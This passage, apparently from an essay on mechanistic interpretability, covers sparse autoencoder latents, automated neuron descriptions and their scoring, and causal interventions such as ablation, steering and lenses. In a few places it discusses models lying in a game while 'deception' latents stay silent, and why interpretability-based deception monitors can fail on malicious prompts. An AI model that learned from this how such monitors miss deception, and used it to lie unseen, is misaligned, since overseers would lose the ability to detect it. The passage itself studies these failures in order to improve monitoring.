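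In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse autoencoders handle such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B and found that latents divide a curve into overlapping patches. On the curve for years, some latents fire on years with a particular last digit, and others carry information about the decade. Only the latents together show where a year lies on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpreters should treat shapes as the basic units, but concede that methods for reassembling a shape from its latents are still unreliable.

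*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions instead of starting from latents. Each region has a centre and a few directions along which activations vary around it. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends this method to models that process both images and text, and cites work by Shafran and colleagues in which such regions helped to locate concepts and steer language models. The researcher also makes choices in this method, such as how many regions to use.

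### The training objective of a sparse autoencoder

Training adjusts a sparse autoencoder's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)·‖d₂‖ + …)

Here x̂ is the copy, the sum b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … from the first section. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy at every position. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ. Without this factor, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the copy by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ. The researcher sets λ, which determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. In a common variant called TopK, the researcher sets a number k instead, and the autoencoder keeps only the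 k most active latents on each input.

Neither term measures whether people can understand a latent, or whether the network's later layers use it. Sparsity can favour latents that don't match the network's own concepts, although researchers hope it will recover them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. We can calculate the penalty if each colour and each shape has a direction of length 1 and the colour directions are at right angles to the shape directions. On a picture of a blue square, a dictionary with six latents activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only "blue square". The sum of the two directions has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Since both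 dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, training will favour the combinations if there is room for nine latents, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues, studying Claude 3 Sonnet, found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In a smaller model, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. So whether the network has "a unit for San Francisco" depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

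Dictionary size also determines which concepts get a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, particularly since several broader latents can identify something together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

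Splitting need not be misleading. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and point out that either one latent or two might be more useful, depending on the purpose. They are more concerned about feature absorption. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Another latent fired on "short" instead. Its direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, and because it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent, it contributed a similar amount of that information. Switching it off damaged the model's answer about the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

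The sparsity penalty explains this as it does the blue square. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can reduce its activity by putting the S information into the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation in an artificial case with four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general concept did not activate whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

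Absorption complicates the idea of misrepresentation. The latent's failure to fire on "short" reflects a gap in the dictionary, not a spelling mistake by the network, because the information is present in the network's activations and the network uses it correctly. Before interpreters call a latent's misfire an error by the network, they need to check whether the information has moved to another latent.

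### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, which determine the random weights from which training starts. To compare the autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose matched each latent in one with a unique latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their average cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two latents is 1 if their directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

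Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two dictionaries twice, once by the weights that determine when a latent fires and once by the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. After the researchers trained seven more autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

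The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good descriptions, which suggests that they aren't all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for telling apart the texts on which it did and didn't fire. Its partner in the other dictionary seemed to respond to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as the full list of features the model uses.

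The amount of disagreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report that TopK autoencoders can reach a consistency score of 0.80 with suitable design choices. Their score is an average over matched latents, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages of shared latents above.

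Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. With longer training, the unstable share fell and levelled off at around 8%.

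The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space, just as axes drawn at different angles can span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues give a related explanation, which is that a curve can be divided into patches in many equally good ways. If this is right, part of the disagreement between seeds comes from looking for single directions when the reproducible unit is larger than one direction.

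Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. This is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the trained network has learned. It also means that a plausible description alone is poor evidence that a latent reflects learning.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

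Some researchers hoped that large enough dictionaries would converge on the network's true units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't break down into smaller ones. They tested the last two properties on eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two dictionaries for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary had already covered that information, which the reconstruction now included twice. They found latents of both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure",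 and the smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere.

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in a larger dictionary resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". If the larger dictionary only split the smaller one's latents, each overlapping latent would resemble just one of them. A larger dictionary therefore adds some latents, splits others and merges others, so we can't treat it as a finer version of the smaller one.

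To test whether the latents were atomic, they trained another autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts, since one can write the same direction as a sum in many ways.

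### Is there one true decomposition?

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much work on sparse autoencoders implicitly relies on a "strong feature hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a network represents everything it computes with along directions, each of which people can understand in isolation. A long enough list of directions would then describe the whole computation, and one could check a model for safety by going through the list. Smith considers it well supported that many concepts lie along directions, but questions whether all do.

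Smith has several objections to relying on a list of concepts. Concepts don't come in natural sizes. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, so it is unclear whether the list should contain "dog" or the breeds. Some internal variables may also have no meaning in terms of the text. A counter in a computer program's loop has a definite job, but nobody could work out what it is by looking only at the program's inputs and outputs. And a system may be able to do something without representing how it does it, a point Smith takes from Dennett. When a chess program chooses a move after searching hundreds of positions, it represents the chosen move but may have no internal state that represents the reason for it.

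The chess case seems to me the most serious for safety, because a model might likewise pursue a goal without any unit that stands for it. None of these objections shows that a particular latent is spurious. They matter most to someone who wants to infer that a model won't deceive because a list of its units doesn't include one for deception.

Researchers who believe in a true decomposition often define features as the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, much like the variables in a program's source code. If there is only one such algorithm, the choice of unit is a factual matter. But even very simple networks leave room for doubt. For example, researchers studied a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. They first described one of its layers as multiplying sines and cosines, without explaining how it did so. Researchers later hypothesized that the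 layer combined approximate squares, and a later study concluded that it approximates a trigonometric integral. The first and last accounts are compatible, since the first describes what the layer achieves and the last describes how. But they suggest different primitives, and defining features as primitives doesn't specify which level of description to use.

Defenders of a decomposition can reply that some choices predict and control a network better than others, whether or not one is uniquely true. In the example of the colours and shapes, six latents, nine latents, or one latent per picture could all describe the network's behaviour on the pictures we have seen. But if the network handles colour separately, the six-latent description predicts that strengthening "blue" will have the same effect on every shape, including a star that wasn't in the original set. The nine-latent description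 makes no prediction about the star.

Goodfire trained a network to predict the next image of a car moving between two hills, and found that the car's position corresponds to a point on a curve in activation space. Moving the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills in the predicted image, but moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump somewhere else. The curve is therefore a better unit than a straight line for controlling the car's position.

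This reply justifies preferring some units to others, but their ranking can depend on the test. Templeton and colleagues found latents easier to interpret than neurons, whereas Mueller and colleagues found them no better for locating the variables in a task. Distributed alignment search did best in that comparison, but it was given the variable to look for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further improvements from non-linear methods, which can pick out units that don't match any linear direction. An explanatory pluralist would expect these results. But the network may still constrain the choice of units a great deal, as the latents that reappear in nearly every run suggest.

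### Disagreements about the unit

Suppose one interpreter has a small dictionary with a latent for French cities, and another has a larger one with separate latents for Paris, Lyon and Marseille. The second may say that the network has units only for particular French cities, not for French cities in general. Both can be describing their own latents correctly, and their descriptions conflict only if they concern the same unit. The interpreters should therefore first compare the directions of their latents and the texts that activate them. If these differ, they still have to decide which dictionary is better for their task. Some cases will be borderline, because any cut-off for treating two latents as the same unit, such as a cosine similarity of 0.7, is a choice. However, a better dictionary wouldn't settle the original dispute between "French city" and "France is coming", because both descriptions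 concern the same unit.

Two teams can also seem to agree because each reports a "deception" latent, even though the latents point in different directions and fire on different texts. Absorption may also explain why the "deception" latents failed to fire during most of the lies in the secret-faction game. A narrower latent, perhaps for bluffing in games, might have fired in place of the general one. Researchers could test this as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", by looking for active latents with a component along the deception direction, removing that component, and checking whether the model still lies.

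## Describing a feature by what activates it

After choosing a unit, interpreters usually look first at the inputs that activate it. For years researchers did this by hand, finding the pictures or sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and writing down what they had in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and grade its own descriptions. Most current methods descend from theirs. On Neuronpedia, people can now search more than 50 million latents and other directions by their descriptions.

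On a purely causal theory of content, a complete account of what makes a unit fire in normal conditions would settle what the unit represents. That account would be only part of the evidence on the other theories. In practice, researchers have only a sample of texts, a short phrase describing them and a score for the phrase.

### From firings to a phrase

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source version of the procedure. They first ran a network over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on this text, compared with only 1% on text closer to the dictionary's training data. The choice of text therefore affects which latents get a description.

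The next step is to choose which firings to show the interpreter. One option is to take the strongest, and another is to sort all the firings by strength into ten equal groups and draw some from each. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest firings were concise and specific but often failed on weaker ones. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases, but some were too broad to be informative. Suppose the French unit fires strongly on French cities and weakly on "Burgundy" and "Normandy". An interpreter who sees only the strongest firings will write "French cities", and one who sees the whole range may write "places in France". Both descriptions summarise their examples correctly, but neither sample shows whether the weak firings belong to the unit's content or are noise.

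A language model then writes the description. According to EleutherAI, which built the open-source version, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by the neuron's activation. Paulo and colleagues instead showed Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked. They acknowledge that this will not work well for a latent whose firing depends on text before the excerpt.

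The procedure has changed only moderately since. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure as taking a sample from across the range of activation strengths and producing a description of 10 to 20 tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses less evidence. It shows GPT-4o only the top-activating excerpts and has it return a description and a score together, so both are based on the same excerpts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses a system from the research organisation Transluce, in which a model trained for the task writes several candidate descriptions of a neuron and the system keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

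The descriptions often go beyond the evidence. GPT-4o-mini described one Llama 3.1 8B latent on Neuronpedia as "instances of the word 'clean' and its variants", and added "indicating a focus on cleanliness and organization". Anyone can check the first part against the text that activates the latent. The second part is wrong if the latent also fires on phrases like "clean energy" and "clean data".

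### Scoring a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored descriptions by simulation. A language model uses the description to predict how strongly the unit will fire on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

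Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed less compute-intensive tests in which the judge only answers yes or no. In detection, the judge gets the description and a whole passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether the unit fires on them. Given the description "French cities" and the passage "She moved to Paris in the spring", the judge should answer yes in detection. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "Paris" is marked and no if "spring" is marked. A description can do better on one test than the other. Suppose a unit fires on "Paris" only in travel writing, and its description is "the word Paris". The description identifies the right token, which helps in fuzzing, but in detection the judge will also predict firing in passages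 about French politics that mention Paris.

With Llama 70B as the judge, detection or fuzzing for 100,000 latents costs between $590 and $680, while the cheaper form of simulation costs $3,600. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A judge can also do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined a fuzzing run stored on Neuronpedia, in which each excerpt was centred on the strongest firing. A rule that answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked was right on almost every item. Giving the judge descriptions of other latents can expose such shortcuts. On ordinary passages cut at random points, the average simulation score for 49 latents was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01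 with shuffled ones. So these descriptions contained information about their latents, though a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Scores also depend on details that have nothing to do with the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied details such as which model wrote the description and how long it could be, and found that they dominate the variance in scores. In one experiment, a language model paraphrased each description three times, and a judge scored all four versions on the same texts. Since a paraphrase has the same content, any difference between the four scores must come from the wording or the judge. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that automated scores barely distinguish one type of sparse autoencoder from another.

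### Precision and recall

Suppose we test two descriptions of the French unit on 100 new passages, with these results:

| Passages that name | Number | Unit fires on | "French city" predicts | "Place in France" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a French city | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| another place in France | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, and it is low when a description is too broad. Recall is the share of actual firings that the description predicts, and it is low when the description is too narrow. The unit fires on 50 passages. "French city" predicts 40 firings, all of which occur, so its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80. "Place in France" predicts 60 firings, of which 50 occur, so its precision is 50/60, or 0.83, and its recall is 1.00.

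Each description classifies 90 passages correctly and has a correlation of 0.82, so neither accuracy nor correlation distinguishes them. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is slightly higher for "place in France" (0.91 versus 0.89).

However, this preference depends on the passages we happened to collect. Suppose the 20 other places are 10 regions, on which the unit fires, and 10 rivers and mountains, on which it doesn't. If we had collected 15 regions and 5 rivers and mountains, "place in France" would have won by 0.96 to 0.84. With 5 regions and 15 rivers and mountains, "French city" would have won by 0.94 to 0.86, even though the unit behaves the same way in both cases.

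Once we notice the pattern, we can improve the description to "French cities and regions", which has perfect precision and recall. These scores don't establish that this is the unit's content, because they treat every mismatch as an error in the description, never as an error by the unit. The disjunction problem therefore returns. By the same method, "French cities and Geneva" would beat "French cities" for the unit that also fires on Geneva. To justify adding regions but not Geneva, we need another kind of evidence, such as whether promoting "France" helps the network in each case.

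### High scores for poor descriptions

Bills and colleagues themselves found that an overly broad description could score well. One of their neurons fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" scored highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that the score depends disproportionately on recall, and warns that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

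The cause is the choice of test passages. Because most units fire rarely, Bills and colleagues scored each description on five passages where the unit fired very strongly and five random ones. The strong ones all contain "don't stop" or a similar phrase, and the random ones seldom contain "stop" at all. Passages that would expose the mistake, such as "the bus stop", rarely appear. Similarly, both descriptions in our example would score perfectly if we left out the 20 passages about other places in France.

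Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculate how likely the test is to miss such a mistake. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

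They then tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted it, and the team checked whether the neuron fired on sentences containing them. The team also searched a large corpus for texts on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron described as "days of the week" fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. Among the 300, higher original scores were not associated with higher F1 scores, though the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

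These results mainly concern the labels. When Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, F1 fell from 0.56 to zero, so the descriptions had captured something. Each neuron may have one content that GPT-4 described badly, several contents, or none that fits in a phrase. A high score doesn't rule out several contents. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automated score was 0.93. Huang and colleagues also point out that descriptions are often vague. People disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the endpoints, so it is unclear what the description predicts for those years.

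In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for better measures by testing 18 of them on units for which they had good labels. They deleted half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and added as many false labels as there were true ones to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases, and five did, including correlation and F1. The score for recall by itself never fell when false labels were added. Researchers are in effect measuring recall when they ask people whether a unit's top examples fit its description. Accuracy failed both tests because most units rarely fire. If a unit fires on one passage in 10,000, predicting that it never fires is 99.99% accurate.

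Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues drew the inputs at random, but failed when half of them came from the unit's strongest firings, as in the method of Bills and colleagues. However, a researcher would need about 10,000 random passages to see such a unit fire once. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead has a language model write some texts that should activate a latent according to its description, along with neutral texts that shouldn't. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated text favour descriptions that are too narrow. If someone described the French unit as "Paris", the unit would fire on all the texts about Paris and on none of the neutral ones, and the test wouldn't show that it also fires on Lyon. A fair test needs near misses to catch descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, but interpreters can include only the ones they think of. For example, they could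 test "Paris" with passages about Lyon and "places in France" with passages about the Loire.

### How the choice of texts changes the description

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how much a description can depend on the texts used to produce it. They studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs when the texts came from the website Quora, sentences beginning with dates when they came from Wikipedia, and descriptions of characters taking things out of pockets and bags when they came from novels. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

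To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

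Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest several causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a theme. The annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.5 patterns per set to more than 1.5.

The result for random directions is the most informative about content. Nobody thinks that a randomly chosen direction has a function in the network, so if it yields patterns as often as a neuron does, a pattern among the top examples is very weak evidence that the neuron represents anything. BERT's neurons may still have content. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that the team examined, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, far more often than chance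 would produce. Such a trend is better evidence than a top-ten list because it holds over the whole range of activations and in every kind of text that the team tried.

The same issue came up again in November 2026, after Goodfire had argued that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, that most neurons fire in one kind of context for one reason, and that automatic descriptions predict their behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) replied that these findings depend on the prompts and documents used to obtain them. People want to interpret networks partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, which is a harder test of a description than familiar text. The post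 recommends testing on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, developers' system prompts, and malicious prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's neurons would look less tidy on such texts. But neuron 221 makes the worry reasonable, since anyone who tested it only on Quora would have thought "questions about songs" was a good description.

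Theories of content differ on how much a failure on strange text counts against a claim about content. A causal theorist who counts only normal conditions can ignore gibberish. So can a teleosemanticist, because training never shaped the unit's response to it. But someone who uses the unit to monitor a model for deception cannot ignore malicious prompts, because that is when the monitor is most needed. A description can therefore be correct about a unit's content and still be unsafe to rely on.

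Descriptions can fail on ordinary text as well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used language models to write new texts similar to those that activated a latent. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret often failed to fire on the new texts, although human raters confirmed the similarity. For example, a latent might fire on "we flew to Lyon" but not on "we took a plane to Lyon". On average, latents in larger dictionaries failed more often.

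A latent may fail to fire on text that fits its label because its real content is narrower than the label, but the dictionary can also cause the failure. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active latents, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. Latents that rarely fire often only just make the top k, so a small change of wording can let another latent displace them even though the evidence for them is still there. When the researchers raised k from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%. With k fixed, the size of the dictionary made little difference. As with absorption, some missed firings are therefore evidence about the autoencoder rather than about what the network represents.

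### One description for many units

Even an accurate description may apply equally well to many other units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that human experts had labelled for an earlier study of the models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

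McCann measures how much a label narrows down which latent it refers to. Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. If nₐ latents share label a, someone who knows the label still has to choose among nₐ of them, which takes log₂ nₐ bits. The average over all N latents is

H(F | A) = Σₐ (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

where F is the latent, A is its label and the sum runs over the labels. The result is about 2.85 bits, as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely latents. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, which is about a third of the total.

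The label could still be right in every case, since 101 latents can have the same content. The "plural nouns" latents come from two models and 18 layers, and a network may well need to carry the same information from one layer to the next. But the latents may also differ in ways that a label of three words, the average length here, doesn't express. In their notes, the experts describe one as firing in algebra and another as firing in several languages, which suggests that some do differ. Researchers have to compare the latents themselves to find out whether two share a content, because latents with different contents can still get the same label.

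The figure of 2.85 bits probably overstates the practical problem, because people who look up a latent usually know which model and layer it belongs to. The collection may also be unusual, since its most common labels are mostly about singular and plural. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more often, but hasn't tested this.

Detection and similar tests can't reveal collisions. They compare a description with the firings of one latent, so if two latents fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes a test that compares latents with their neighbours. For each latent, researchers would find the others whose firings overlap most with its own, and collect passages on which only one of the two fires. A judge would then use the description to decide which passages belong to the latent. A score of 0.5 would mean that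 the description distinguishes the latent from its neighbours no better than guessing. McCann also suggests dividing a latent's detection score by the number of latents that share its label, which would take less work. This correction seems too harsh, because it would cut the score of a "plural nouns" latent by a factor of 101 even if all 101 represented plural nouns.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses related tests, in which a model has to pick a unit's description from a set of ten, or pick the five excerpts that belong to the unit from a set of ten. The tests are harder when the alternatives are more similar. For example, a unit for plural nouns is much harder to tell from another unit for plural nouns than from one for French cities.

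Some of the experts' notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention that a latent predicts words such as "are" and "were", which is a different kind of evidence from what activates it. If two latents fire on exactly the same plural nouns but only one promotes "are", no test of what activates them can tell them apart.

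## Describing a feature by what it does in the network

To find out whether a "plural nouns" latent promotes "are", researchers have to follow what happens after it fires. They can change its activation and rerun the later layers, or calculate from the network's weights which words it makes more likely.

### Removing, amplifying and swapping activations

In ablation, researchers remove a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and compare the network's output before and after. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 60% after "Lyon is a city in", but only 35% once the French unit is set to zero. The unit contributed to that prediction, but the drop doesn't show what it contributed, since losing a signal for "French city", "place in France" or "France is coming" could have the same effect. If the output doesn't change, the result is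 even harder to interpret, because the unit may do nothing, or other units may carry the same signal and compensate. The replacement value also matters. If a unit's activation normally stays near 5, setting it to zero may damage the output because zero is an unusual value, not because information is missing.

Amplification, or steering, turns a unit up instead. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asked. The company had added the bridge latent's vector to the model's representation of every word (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). This is good evidence of what the latent can cause, but weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use, because activations far above the normal range may have effects that normal ones lack. Effects also don't always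 grow steadily with strength. For example, turning the "unsafe and risky code" latent either up or down reduced the same behaviour.

Swapping, also called activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Lyon is a city in" and "Turin is a city in". Researchers copy some activations from one run into the other. If copying the activations of a group of units from the Turin run makes the model answer "Italy" in the Lyon run, those units carry information about the country, and later layers use it on prompts of this kind. The network produced each copied value itself, but the combination of copied and surrounding activations may be unusual.

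A well-chosen pair of stories can also provide evidence about the French unit. One begins "She moved to Paris in the spring" and the other "She moved to Turin in the spring". At the word "Paris", we set the unit to the value it has at "Turin", then let the model continue the story. If the unit only predicts the next word, this should make little difference, because the next word isn't "France". If the continuation no longer mentions French lessons two sentences later, later layers have used the unit's signal as information about where she lives.

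### Information that nothing uses

Probes can often recover a property from activations even if the network doesn't use it. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, so a probe could learn to tell "Lyon" from "Turin" from its activations, but that wouldn't show that the network represents French cities. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) compared how well probes recovered linguistic properties from BERT with how much removing those properties harmed BERT's word predictions, and found no correlation. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internal mechanisms of networks at Northeastern University, reduces many questions about how a network works to what it knows and what it uses.

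Harding's criteria require use as well as information, and the training formula gives another reason to require use. If no later part of the network responds to a neuron, the neuron's effect on the loss, ∂L/∂a, is zero, and the formula doesn't change its incoming weights. Unless later layers used the neuron earlier in training, training hasn't shaped it to detect anything, and its correlation with French cities is a by-product. On a purely causal theory, it would still have content. However, researchers establish only that a network doesn't use a signal on the texts they tried, and a neuron that responds to a rare situation can look unused on ordinary text.

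### Reading off the promoted words

A language model scores each token by multiplying its final activations by a matrix, W_U, that has one row of weights per token. If a unit adds a direction d to the residual stream, researchers can multiply d by the same matrix to see which tokens get the highest and lowest scores. This method, called the logit lens, requires no input text and produces lists like the one for "say Texas".

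The logit lens treats every layer as if it stored concepts along the directions they will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with W_U, while earlier layers may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the rows of W_U for "Paris" and "France" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit halfway through the network that adds (1, 0) appears to promote "Paris" under the logit lens. But if the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the unit promotes "France".

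The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do with a small change. In the notation of *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), slightly simplified, it calculates

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at token t or a later one. The average is over many prompts and pairs of positions. Researchers then read the largest entries of W_U · J · d instead of W_U · d. In the example above, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the J-lens correctly gives "France". For each prompt, calculating J takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, but researchers only have to do this once per model.

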